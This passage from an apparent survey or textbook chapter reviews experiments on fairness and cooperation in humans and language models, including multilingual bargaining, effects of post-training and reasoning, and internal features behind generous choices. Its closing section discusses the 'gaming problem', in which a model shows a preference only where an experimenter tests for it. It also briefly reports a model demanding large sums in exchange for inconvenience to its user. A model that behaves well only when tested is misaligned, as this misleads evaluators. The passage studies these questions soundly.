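Some rejections do not fit inequity aversion. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau rejected offers of more than half about as often as they rejected low ones. A responder who accepts 60 percent of a pot gets 20 percent of the pot more than the proposer, so accepting is worth 0.6 − 0.2β in the Fehr–Schmidt model. That is at least 0.4 for any β up to 1, while rejecting is worth 0. Henrich and colleagues attribute these rejections to local gift-giving customs. In these societies, accepting a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in at any time and puts the recipient in a subordinate position.

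Gifts in dictator games also varied across three of the societies. The most common gift was half among the Orma of Kenya and 10 percent among the Hadza. Every Tsimane dictator gave something, and the average gift was 32 percent.

Henrich and colleagues suggest that players looked for a familiar situation that resembled the game and then did what was appropriate there. The Orma called a game about contributing to a common pool *harambee*, their word for village collections to build schools and roads, and contributed 58 percent of their money. Aché hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to find and share, and some may have thought of the pool in the same way. The Orma chose the name themselves, but these analogies are otherwise the researchers' interpretations. A regression gives them some support. The societies' rankings on how much people gain from working together and how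 much they rely on markets explained 68 percent of the variation in average offers, though that figure is imprecise because there were fewer than 20 groups. Sex, age and relative wealth did not predict what individuals offered.

The field researchers' verbal explanation of the rules is probably not the main source of these differences. The analogies depend on where the pot came from, who the other player is and what a gift commits someone to. A version with trays and handles would not change any of these.

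### Why refusing an advantage varies more

Blake and colleagues' study of children in seven societies used such trays and handles, and culture still affected the results. Children in the United States and Canada refused a smaller share than their partner's by age 4 to 6, but children in Mexico did not do so until about 10. Refusals of a larger share varied much more, appearing in only three of the seven societies.

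Blake and colleagues argue that refusing a smaller share is useful under almost any local norms, because it stops a rival from getting ahead and shows that a child won't put up with exploitation. Refusing a larger share goes strongly against a child's immediate interest, so children may do it only where adults teach and enforce equality, or where a reputation for fairness brings later benefits. That would fit the results from the United States and Canada. The results from Uganda are harder to explain. The schools there had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who might have promoted Western norms, but Blake and colleagues did not test this.

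Part of the contrast may arise because children give up one sweet when they refuse the smaller share but four when they refuse the larger one. Children in the four societies where the larger share was accepted may therefore dislike being ahead, but not enough to give up four sweets. A choice that requires giving up less, such as one between (3, 1) and (2, 2), might reveal this aversion. Blake and colleagues also note that it could appear in adolescence or adulthood.

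Even this nearly wordless task requires a child to make several assumptions:

- **Ownership:** The sweets on a child's tray may already seem to belong to that child, or they may seem to belong to the experimenter until somebody pulls a handle.
- **Windfalls:** Neither child earned the sweets. A society may have one rule for dividing a lucky find and another for dividing the product of work.
- **Strangers:** Some pairs knew each other and others did not. In the Mexican village, which has about 500 inhabitants, a high proportion did, and Blake and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced envy.
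- **The experimenter's wishes:** An adult built a handle for refusing, and a child might infer that a good child sometimes uses it.

A tester can vary these assumptions but cannot remove them. One version of the test could let the chooser earn the payoff, and another could replace the stranger with a colleague. If two groups differ only when the payoff is a windfall, they probably differ in their rules about windfalls rather than in general concern for others. The same comparison would work for a language model, since a menu of bare numbers does not show who earned the points either.

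### One game in several languages

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct multilingual test of how models divide resources in *The Language of Bargaining*. They paired four older OpenAI and Anthropic models in every combination to bargain over a pot, typically of 100 units, in an ultimatum game that allowed several rounds of talk. They ran 360 games in each language.

| Language | Average first offer | Games ending in acceptance |
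|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |

First offers were about 5 units (roughly 0.4 standard deviations) lower in Punjabi than in English. Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, but the drop in Hindi could be due to chance. The same four models played all the games, so the results are better evidence about those models than about language models in general.

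Sinha and colleagues wrote the instructions in English in every condition. For the Indian languages but not English, they added a line telling the model to speak and bargain only in the target language. That line could explain some of the difference from English, but it cannot explain why offers were lower in Punjabi than in Hindi and Gujarati, which had the same line. When they reworded the line or wrote it in the target language, offers were still lowest in Punjabi.

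The lower acceptance in Gujarati could reflect noisier choices rather than a different attitude to unfairness. The average first offer was almost the same as in English, and most offers were worth accepting, so a model that chooses with more noise will reject more of them. In the random-utility model, λ measures how strongly choices follow preferences. If we treat all offers as equally attractive, reducing λ by about a third lowers acceptance from 93 to 84 percent with no change in alpha.

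Other studies use games in which players choose whether to cooperate. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) built software that runs the same game across models and languages, and used it to test four models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese. The models often cooperated more in English in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated most in French in the coordination game. A ranking of languages by cooperation in one game therefore does not necessarily hold in another.

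Buscemi and colleagues also score how inconsistent each model is across languages, using the variance of its average results in each language. Mistral Large was the least consistent. They divide each score by the highest one, so the scores rank the models but do not show whether the differences between languages are large.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, reused FAIRGAME's prisoner's dilemma prompts in 10,000 games with five more recent models. They multiplied the payoffs by constants from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Within every model, the effect was about twice as large in some languages as in others. The most cooperative language also differed from model to model. If a Chinese prompt evoked a shared set of Chinese norms, we might expect it to move most models in the same direction.

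*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* reports a similar result for messages between players. In this 2025 study, letting agents exchange messages in Arabic lowered Llama 4 Maverick's penalties, while GPT-4o's penalties generally rose slightly when agents exchanged messages, whether in English, Arabic or Vietnamese.

The largest language effect appears in *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which examines a different kind of trade-off, how much money models would accept in return for inconvenience to their user. Changing the prompt from English to another language usually raised the amount, in some cases a hundredfold. Llama settled for 1 to 10 euros in other versions of the prompt, but refused anything under 1,000 euros in Chinese. Differences in the cost of living do not explain the pattern, and it is hard to think of a cultural difference that would.

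### A mistranslated goal

Han and colleagues found a fault in the translated FAIRGAME prompts whose effects could easily be mistaken for a cultural difference. The game states its outcomes as penalties, and the English prompt tells the player to keep them low. The Arabic and Chinese prompts list the same penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward, although native speakers had edited the machine translations. Because they kept this wording to match the published test, Han and colleagues decline to attribute differences between the language versions to language or culture.

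If players mistake the penalties for rewards, selfish players look cooperative and cooperative players look selfish. When both players choose option A, each gets a penalty of 6, and when both choose B, each gets 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. A selfish player who wants a low penalty chooses A, so the researchers count B as cooperation. But a selfish player who mistakes the penalties for rewards prefers B, since 10 is more than 6 and 2 is more than 0. A cooperative player who makes the same mistake prefers A, because 6 each is better than 2 each.

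Some models did behave this way. At the larger payoff scales, Qwen3 cooperated 68 percentage points less when told "You are cooperative" than when told "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, the difference was 91 points. The faulty goal sentence cannot fully explain this, because it appears in only two of the five languages, and even a complete reversal in both would lower the average by only 40 points. Qwen3 must also have reversed the instruction in at least one correctly worded language. It may have misread the penalties there too, but Han and colleagues did not test whether the models understood the game.

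### Comparing models with national populations

A model's choices could also resemble those of people in a particular country, whatever language the model uses. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares models' answers to a moral questionnaire and the World Values Survey with those of American and Chinese participants. The models' answers were closer to the Americans' answers. They moved towards the Chinese participants' answers when researchers prompted the model in Chinese, when they told it that it was from China, and when a Chinese company had made it. Each of these had its own effect, so if researchers change the language and the stated nationality together, they cannot tell which one mattered.

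A model can be closer to American than to Chinese participants and still be far from both, so this comparison does not show that its values are American. Surveys also collect statements about values, which are a poor guide to how a model divides money. Using a population's language with a model does not necessarily make its answers more like that population's. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared two models' choices about risk with those of people in Nanjing and Hong Kong. Both models' choices were further from those of the local respondents in Chinese than in English.

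Another objection is that people in the same country give different answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between responses that expressed different values. In every country, substantial numbers of people fell on each side of both value dimensions. Choices about fairness also varied within the small Hadza population, where camps' average offers differed by 13 percentage points. A comparison with people should therefore include the spread of their choices as well as the average.

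Researchers have also given models a cultural identity and had them play allocation games. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) used web searches to write profiles of six small-scale societies, then instructed GPT-3.5 to answer as a typical member of each. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The model answered yes or no to divisions from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and the researchers repeated each task 100 times per society. Its answers differed significantly between societies in both the dictator and the ultimatum game. The simulated Machiguenga and Tsimane were more self-interested than the simulated Aché, as in the field experiments.

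The simulated players matched real people less closely in the ultimatum game, where they consistently rejected more offers. The real Tsimane and Aché rejected none. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the profiles may reflect societies that have become more involved in markets since the original experiments, but only new experiments with people could confirm that.

A profile that describes a society as sharing its food gives the model a strong hint about how to play. The Hadza would be a harder test because the study describes them as having strong sharing ethics, yet Hadza dictators most often gave 10 percent. Henrich and colleagues report that many hunters share meat only because they fear the social consequences of refusing. The profiles also came mostly from Western authors, as González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge, so a model may reproduce an outsider's picture of a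 society.

### Separating language, culture and skill

Suppose a model offers 45 percent in English and 35 percent in Punjabi. To explain the difference, researchers would need to check separately whether the translation changed the game, whether the model understands Punjabi less well, and whether Punjabi evokes different norms.

Back-translation tests the wording. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the Punjabi prompt back into English, and the experimenter compares the two English versions. This would probably have caught the FAIRGAME prompts that asked players to maximise a reward. It is less likely to catch a word that has the right meaning but the wrong associations, such as a word for "offer" that implies charity. Native speakers should therefore also read the prompt and describe the situation it brings to mind.

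Comprehension questions test whether a model understands the game in each language. The experimenter asks what both players receive after every possible choice, and whether a higher number is better for them. Sinha and colleagues instead used software to check that the models replied in the requested language, which they did in about 90 to 98 percent of cases. A model can pass that check by writing fluent Punjabi and still misread the payoffs. González Bonorino and colleagues used step-by-step explanations to check that GPT-3.5 understood the divisions, but they were comparing cultural profiles, not languages.

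The way a study handles unusable replies can also make poor skill look like selfishness. Han and colleagues recorded a defection when their software could not interpret a reply after three attempts. They limited the problem by flagging any run in which this happened in more than 2 percent of decisions. Testers should report these failures separately for each language.

Models do not necessarily do worse in languages with less training text. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared the answers of 19 models in more than 100 languages with 40 million human answers to dilemmas about whom to save. Most models did not match people's preferences closely, but they matched them about as well in languages with little training text as in widely used ones.

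A version of the test with almost no language gives a baseline. The experimenter shows the same digits and option labels in every condition, plus one short translated line identifying the model's own payoff. If the gap between English and Punjabi disappears, the longer instructions probably caused it. If it remains and the model answers the comprehension questions equally well in both languages, evoked norms become a more plausible explanation. The experimenter can also estimate λ separately for each language, because poor understanding often makes choices noisier, while different norms should change alpha or beta. None of the three multilingual game studies by Sinha, Buscemi and Han and their colleagues reports such a baseline.

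An experimenter can isolate the culture that a prompt evokes by varying language and nationality independently, as *Made-in China, Thinking in America* does with surveys. In a fairness test, the model would play in English and in Punjabi, with and without being told that it comes from Punjab. If it offered less in English when told this than when not, that would show that the model associates Punjab with lower offers. Testing whether people in Punjab actually make lower offers would require giving them the same game.

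## Learned text, recalled experiments and trained dispositions

A model can learn from human text how people in a particular region are supposed to bargain, as well as the results of fairness experiments. Textbooks, blogs and lecture notes describe the ultimatum game in detail, so a model that offers half may simply have learned that half is the usual offer.

A model's fair choice could come from at least three sources, each of which leads to different predictions. The model may recall a published experiment and repeat its result. It may imitate how people generally behave in text, most of which describes families, markets and quarrels rather than experiments. Or post-training may have given it a disposition to be generous, for instance because the people who rated its answers preferred generous ones.

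| Source of the fair choice | If the game is new | If the payoffs change | If post-training is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a published experiment | Disappears, unless the model recognises a known game | Stays at the published result | Remains, because the experiments were in the original text |
| Imitation of people in text | Follows the customs of the nearest familiar situation | Changes roughly as people's choices would | Remains, with more of the variety found among people |
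| Disposition from post-training | Carries over, if training covered enough situations | Depends on what training rewarded | Weakens or disappears |

A model might also recall a theory instead of a result. John Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning compare two economics students in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. One has memorised that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and fails when the exam changes the payoffs. The other has memorised the definition of a Nash equilibrium and can apply it to any game. A model that has learned the Fehr–Schmidt formula could apply it to unpublished payoffs, and its choices would look like a preference. A new game can therefore rule out recall of a particular result, but not recall of a theory.

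### Whether models copy published results

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to play the ultimatum game with pots from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a user, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The paper sorted the answers into three modes: payoff-maximising (offer almost nothing), human-like (offer close to half) and altruistic (offer considerably more than half).

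| Model | Average offer | Average smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The same model could make very different offers in different roles. According to the regression estimates, Llama 3.3 offered about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, and about 7 percent when it advised a person who faced an AI. Its average offer of 44 percent resembles a human one partly because it combines very generous offers with very low ones.

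Araujo and Uhlig also consider a "Parrot Mode", in which models copy answers from the experimental literature. They dismiss it in a footnote because their analysis of the models' written rationales suggests that copying plays little or no role. This argument works only if a rationale shows what caused the offer. Later in the paper, they warn that rationales do not reliably show that coherent optimisation produced an offer, and the same caution applies to copying. A model trained on reports that people give half could give half for that reason, yet write a rationale about fairness that mentions no experiment. The models were prompted to write the rationale before the numbers, so the rationale may have influenced the offer, but that doesn't show where either came from.

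Their results give further reasons to distrust the rationales. Many models kept using the language of fairness while moving away from equal splits as the pot or the opponent changed. The most common justification for a generous offer was that it reduced the risk of rejection. Llama 3.3 offered another AI 92 percent, yet as the responder in the same game it would accept about 2 percent of $10. Offering that much to avoid rejection makes no sense if the other AI is assumed to behave the same way. Some rationales recommended "tit-for-tat" in a game with only one round, or claimed that an altruistic split was a Nash equilibrium. These look like game theory phrases that the models had learned and misapplied, so they do little to rule out copying.

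The offers themselves are better evidence. People mostly offer 40 to 50 percent, so a model that averages 68 percent or 7.5 percent is not repeating the published results. GPT-5 mini could still be repeating the theory, because its rationales give the textbook argument for offering the minimum.

The DeepSeek model fits the recall explanation better. The regression estimates its offers to a person at 46 to 50 percent of the pot, whatever the pot's size and whether the model was playing or advising. It offered an AI responder 54 percent of $10 but only 6 percent of $10,000 when playing, and 10 percent of any pot when advising. Most published experiments pair people with people, and the model consistently offered about half when the responder was a person. But it could also have learned from ordinary text that people expect half and software doesn't. To separate these explanations, an experimenter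 would need a situation that people often write about but economists have not turned into an experiment.

Horton and colleagues test copying more directly, using six of Charness and Rabin's menus. They consider the original paper "almost certainly" part of every model's training data. When the models were given no instructions about what to care about, their choices differed considerably from people's. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the highest total payoff, and Llama 3 70B was more selfish.

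These differences rule out faithful copying of the published percentages in those prompts, but the literature may still have influenced the choices. A network can train on a paper and still be unable to recall its results when shown a pair of payoffs, and a model that picks the highest total may be applying what it has read about efficiency. An experimenter could ask the model, in a separate conversation, what Charness and Rabin's participants chose. If it gives the correct figure but chooses differently itself, it can recall the result and is not copying it. If it can't give the figure, the comparison provides little evidence about whether it copies results it does remember.

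Horton and colleagues also varied a fairness question to see whether GPT-4's answers depended on the published example. In the original survey, a shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, and about 82 percent of people called this unfair. The researchers gave GPT-4 political identities from socialist to libertarian and asked it to judge price rises of different sizes. They then changed the product and the event, translated the question into ten languages, and had GPT-4 write versions intended to produce different answers. In all the versions, GPT-4 generally judged the price rises to be fairer when its assigned identity was further to the right, although the order was less clear around the centre in the translated version. The original survey did not report its participants' politics, so recalling it cannot explain this pattern. GPT-4 had probably learned from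 text more generally how political views relate to opinions about prices.

Disguising the game as currency trading in the Federal Reserve study reduced some models' offers to zero. This would be expected if the models had been recalling known experiments, but the disguise also changed the player's role and who owned the money.

Models can also imitate several kinds of chooser when told to. When Horton and colleagues told models to care only about fairness, only about the total or only about their own payoff, the models mostly chose accordingly. A mixture of these three characters, weighted to match people's choices in the six menus, then predicted people's choices in Charness and Rabin's two-stage games with about half the mean squared error of models without a character (0.094 against 0.182). As a control, *General Social Agents* (2025) used characters with irrelevant interests, such as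 taxidermy and swimming, which generally did little to improve the match with people's choices. These results don't explain why a model without instructions favours selfish, efficient or equal choices, but post-training is an obvious candidate.

### The same model before and after post-training

Developers of some open-weight models also release the base model, which is the network before post-training. This lets researchers compare the two versions on the same test. A formula that Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, take from earlier work shows what the comparison might reveal. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the ideal result of training is:

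probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward / k)

The reward is the score that training gives an answer, and k controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. Suppose a base model chooses an even split 30 percent of the time, and training rewards that choice 1 point more than any other. If k is 0.5, the even split becomes exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to the alternatives, which raises its probability to about 76 percent. But if the base model never chose an even split, the probability would remain zero. On this account, post-training selects among behaviours that the model learned from text, so trained dispositions and imitation are not fully separate sources of behaviour.

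Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, negotiation, persuasion and repeated matrix games. They measured the probability each model gave to options such as "accept" and "reject" and correlated it with people's choices. Base models predicted those choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, post-trained models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons. The advantage also shifted within bargaining games, where post-trained models did better in 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round, but base models did better in 82 of 86 from the second round on.

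Textbooks are full of one-shot games, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training may strengthen textbook answers. The post-trained models' predictions were also closer to the Nash equilibrium (an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models). In later rounds, people retaliate and hold grudges, which raters are less likely to approve of. The base models' success in predicting those rounds suggests that they had learned these habits from text and that post-training made them less likely. But the study measured how well models predict people, not how generous the models are. A base model that predicts refusals well may be imitating a person who cares about fairness, without itself giving any weight to the other player.

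*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied the models' own choices. It tested seven families of open-weight models at three stages: as base models, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played 200 rounds together and could see up to 40 earlier rounds. The table shows how often they cooperated. The first figure is for the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, and the second is for the least favourable.

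| Game | Base model | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a shared pool | 60% → 57% | 43% → 34% | 42% → 31% |
| Take less from a shared resource | 68% → 66% | 31% → 27% | 24% → 20% |
| Pay so that two others gain | 54% → 54% | 16% → 13% | 12% → 9% |
| Volunteer when one volunteer is enough | 81% → 70% | 52% → 42% | 46% → 34% |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 87% → 87% | 81% → 75% | 85% → 76% |

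These averages count against the idea that post-training generally makes models more generous. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback produced the offers above half in their ultimatum game, but they did not test any model before and after that training. Liu and colleagues did not run an ultimatum or dictator game, so their results do not refute this suggestion, and their one-shot results are consistent with a similar effect in some games. In the shared-pool game, preference or reward training raised one-shot cooperation by about 9 percentage points over the previous stage, although it made almost no difference in repeated play.

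The base models' higher cooperation rates may also overstate their concern for others. In the game where a player gives up points so that two others gain, they cooperated 53 to 54 percent of the time, whether the others' combined gain was 2.4 times the player's loss or only 1.1 times. A model choosing at random would cooperate at about the same rate. Post-training could therefore have lowered cooperation by raising λ, the sensitivity of choices to payoffs in the random-utility model, without reducing the weight on other players. Averages across seven model families could hide one base model that nearly always cooperates and another that almost never does. The prompts also gave players the goal of earning points in the long run, and post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so post-trained models may have cooperated less because they followed that goal more closely. To tell whether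 post-training changed the models' preferences, researchers would have to estimate preference and noise separately for each model.

Post-training also made models respond more to earlier rounds. When Liu and colleagues extended the visible history from 2 rounds to 40, average cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after training on example answers and 11 points after the final stage. Most of the change appeared before any training on preferences or rewards. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may stop cooperating after its partner defects, and that neither then readily resumes.

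In a separate test with prepared histories, they told models either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99 percent chance of another. Contributions to the shared pool averaged 74 percent in the last round and 73 percent when another was likely. Expected repayment cannot explain the last-round contributions. Concern for the group could explain them, but so could noise, habit or a failure to account for what "last round" implies.

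Post-training moves different models in different directions. In *Coopshift*, the Nemotron-Cascade family became more cooperative again after a later stage of instruction-following training. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on questions where cultural norms conflict with personal preferences. After post-training, Llama moved furthest towards allowing personal preferences and Qwen moved slightly that way, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following norms. A researcher who finds that a fair choice disappears in one base model therefore cannot assume that it will disappear in another.

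A conversational prompt can also make a test unfair to a base model, which continues text and may not treat a question as something to answer. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with an unfinished line of structured data that required a decision as its next word. With looser wording, the probability that base models assigned to valid decisions fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. If a base model gives scattered answers to a conversational prompt, the prompt may be the problem.

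### What reasoning does to a generous answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to recognise a game and work out its textbook solution. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether reasoning changes giving and punishment. The models are several generations old, but the study covers four families and compares each with and without reasoning, with 100 runs per game.

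| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Average gift in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

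Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. When one player failed to cooperate with another, GPT-4o paid to punish that player in 98 percent of trials and o1 in 59 percent. With reasoning, Gemini's rate fell from 100 to 81 percent, but DeepSeek's rose from 95 to 100 percent. Reasoning also raised the smallest share that DeepSeek accepted in the ultimatum game from 10 to 22 percent, while o1 and the Gemini reasoning model accepted slightly less than their non-reasoning counterparts. These results suggest that reasoning does not simply make models selfish, since that should have reduced costly punishment in every model.

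Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in whether they reason before answering. Claude gives the cleanest comparison because the same model can be tested with and without extended thinking. Extended thinking reduced Claude's dictator gifts by 9 percentage points, but affected its cooperation much less than the differences between GPT-4o and o1 might suggest. The very large drops in the OpenAI and Gemini rows could therefore come partly from how developers trained the reasoning models.

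Li and Shirado also found that GPT-4o contributed to the public good in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 percent when they had it reason in 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first decision reduced contributions by a similar proportion. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one five-step plan ended with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A plan like that introduces a selfish goal, so the drop does not show what the model would choose after thinking neutrally about the payoffs.

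Reasoning had the opposite effect in HarvestBench, where Claude Haiku 4.5 spared nearly all the animals under the moral briefing when it could reason and very few when it couldn't. Both results may occur because reasoning helps a model pursue the goal it infers from the task. In an economics game, that goal may be to win points, as in a textbook, while the farm briefing made moral behaviour part of the score. If so, answers given with and without reasoning may draw on different parts of what a model has learned, and testers should report both.

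### Features behind a gift

Researchers can also look for the source of a generous choice inside the network. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in a dictator game. At each step, the model's internal activity is a long list of numbers in which many signals overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often connect a feature to a recognisable theme by looking at which tokens it makes more likely.

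They began with two prompts that differed in a single word, telling the model that it was a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1 percent of the money when called generous, 22.1 percent when called selfish, and 46.4 percent with neither word, so its default was close to its generous behaviour. They then repeated the comparison with eight variations in wording and amounts, and kept 2,048 features whose activity differed consistently between the generous and selfish versions.

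To test whether these features affected the gift, the researchers ran the generous prompt but replaced some of the features' activity with values from the selfish prompt. They had sorted some of the features into two groups, one more active in multi-step reasoning tasks, such as mathematical word problems, and the other in quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Replacing the 328 reasoning features reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. Replacing the 327 quick-judgement features reduced it by 1.0 point, and an equally large random set of unclassified features reduced it by 0.6.

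Zhang and colleagues also combined the features into a single direction and shifted the model's activity along it under a neutral prompt. Shifting it one way moved gifts towards half, and the other way towards zero. The shift had similar effects in other games, including a trust game, where the average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent in one direction and fell to 2.8 percent in the other. It barely changed the answers to three numerical puzzles unrelated to sharing, so it did not simply make the model write larger numbers.

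These interventions make it less likely that narrow recall fully explains this model's choices. A stored result from one dictator-game paper would not explain why the same internal direction gradually changes gifts and also changes investments in a different game. But the interventions do not show whether the behavior comes from imitation or post-training, because the researchers tested only a post-trained model. They could repeat the experiment on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. If the same features changed the base model's gifts, the model probably learned them from text, and post-training at most changed how active they are by default.

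It is also unclear what the features represent. The researchers found them by using the words "generous" and "selfish", so the features may reflect an instruction to play a character, and the model's default answer may depend on other features as well. The researchers labelled some features "fairness" because they made words like "split" and "equal" more likely, and most of the fairness features belonged to the group associated with reasoning. But those words are also common in mathematical word problems, which the researchers used to identify that group, so some of the apparent fairness features might concern division in arithmetic. In a dictator game, dividing 100 by two would produce the same answer as concern for the other player.

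### The gaming problem

None of this evidence traces a fair choice to a single source, so it remains an open question whether a choice learned from human text can count as evidence of a preference at all. The strongest doubts come from a related debate about sentience, the capacity to have feelings. Researchers look for behavioural markers of sentience in animals, such as tending a wound or giving up food to avoid pain. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argue that these markers lose their value as evidence when a language model produces them. Human text is full of people expressing feelings and describing how creatures with feelings behave, so a model trained on it can produce the markers whether or not it feels anything. They call this the gaming problem. It can arise because training rewards the outputs we would use as evidence, even if there is no intention to deceive.

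The argument carries over to fairness tests if we ask how much a choice should change our minds. By Bayes' rule:

odds of a preference after the test = odds before × (chance of a fair choice with the preference / chance of a fair choice without it)

In an invented example, a model that cares about the other player would split evenly in a dictator game 95 percent of the time, and a model that has only learned what people say about such games would do so 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 95 / 90 ≈ 1.06, so an even split is almost no evidence that the model cares. If the experimenter finds an unfamiliar version in which the first model would still split evenly 95 percent of the time but the second only 30 percent, the ratio rises to 95 / 30 ≈ 3.2. Experimenters testing capuchins for inequity aversion don't have to rule out learning from text.

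But a system could display every marker of sentience, such as signs of pain, without feeling anything, whereas if a preference is only a pattern of choice, as economists usually define it, a system that shows the whole pattern has the preference. A system can still fake a preference by showing the pattern only where an experimenter tests for it. For example, a model might divide money equally whenever it recognises a question about dividing money, but take everything when it manages a shared budget. For behavioural preferences, the gaming problem is therefore mainly that the choices may not extend beyond the test.

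The opposite view is that the origin of a preference does not matter if the choices are coherent and guide action. People learn fairness too. Older children in the United States refuse a larger share, while children in several other societies accept it, which suggests that teaching and local norms matter. We would not say that a nine-year-old who gives up four sweets has no preference because adults taught her to share. Economics students, like language models, have read about the ultimatum game. An experimenter might exclude the students from a study because their answers are hard to interpret, but would not conclude that they have no preferences.

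There is good evidence that models choose coherently, at least within one kind of task. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models make 25 divisions between themselves and another agent, with a different price of giving each time. They scored the choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means that one consistent ranking of outcomes could explain them all. The score falls if a model contradicts itself, for example by choosing division A over B once and B over A another time when both were available each time. The models averaged between 0.968 and 0.999, compared with 0.860 to 0.967 for people in comparable studies. Random choices scored significantly lower than any of the models.

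Coherence alone is a weak test. A chooser who keeps everything every time gets a perfect score of 1, and so does one who always maximises the total. The models' earlier answers also stayed in the conversation, which makes consistency easier. Wang and colleagues found that giving a model a character, such as an occupation, changed its preferences in several economic games but did not significantly affect its coherence. A model that can be coherent as both a selfish character and a generous one seems to have learned how to play consistent characters. Defenders can reply that people also behave differently as parents, employees and negotiators, but would need to show that a model, like a person, brings some of the same concerns to each role.

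Sceptics also need to show that familiar text explains the particular choices, not just that fairness experiments were in the training data. One way is to train two otherwise similar models, one of them without any description of economic games. If only the model trained on those descriptions chose fairly, recall would be the likely source. If both did, the sceptic would have to argue that the models were imitating ordinary text, and then explain why learning to share from text disqualifies a preference when learning it from parents does not. One possible answer is that children experience giving something up and being left out, while predicting text involves neither. That answer may be right about feelings, but it is less persuasive about choices. In *Social Priors*, further training on documents was enough to change whom a model preferred to work for, so text can alter a model's choices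 as well as its descriptions of itself.

Defenders of the claim that a model has other-regarding preferences need to show that one set of weights on its own payoff and the other player's explains its choices across games with no familiar story, and does so better than a simple rule such as picking two identical numbers. They also need cases in which the model, without being told to be fair, gives up something it otherwise pursues. Finally, they need to show that the model considers others when nobody has asked about sharing, for instance by leaving enough computing time for a second agent while working on another task. A sceptic could still deny that a model meeting these conditions feels anything about unfairness, but could deny that it has a preference in the economist's sense only by holding it to a stricter standard than people.

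## Whether the measured preferences stay the same and predict behaviour

A claim that one set of weights explains a model's choices has to pass three checks. The model should make the same choice when an experimenter repeats a question or changes only irrelevant details. Weights estimated from one kind of task should match those estimated from another. And the weights should predict what the model does in situations not used to estimate them.

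A test's stability limits how well it can predict behaviour. If two rounds of the same test correlate at r, and the errors in each round are independent, the test's scores cannot correlate with anything else at more than √r. The social value orientation slider had a correlation of 0.915 between rounds when people were tested a week apart, so its scores could correlate with other behaviour at up to 0.96. If the correlation between rounds were only 0.25, the limit would be 0.5. But stability doesn't guarantee prediction, because a model that always writes "5" is perfectly stable even though its answers predict nothing about how it would treat anyone.

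### Stable answers and expected value

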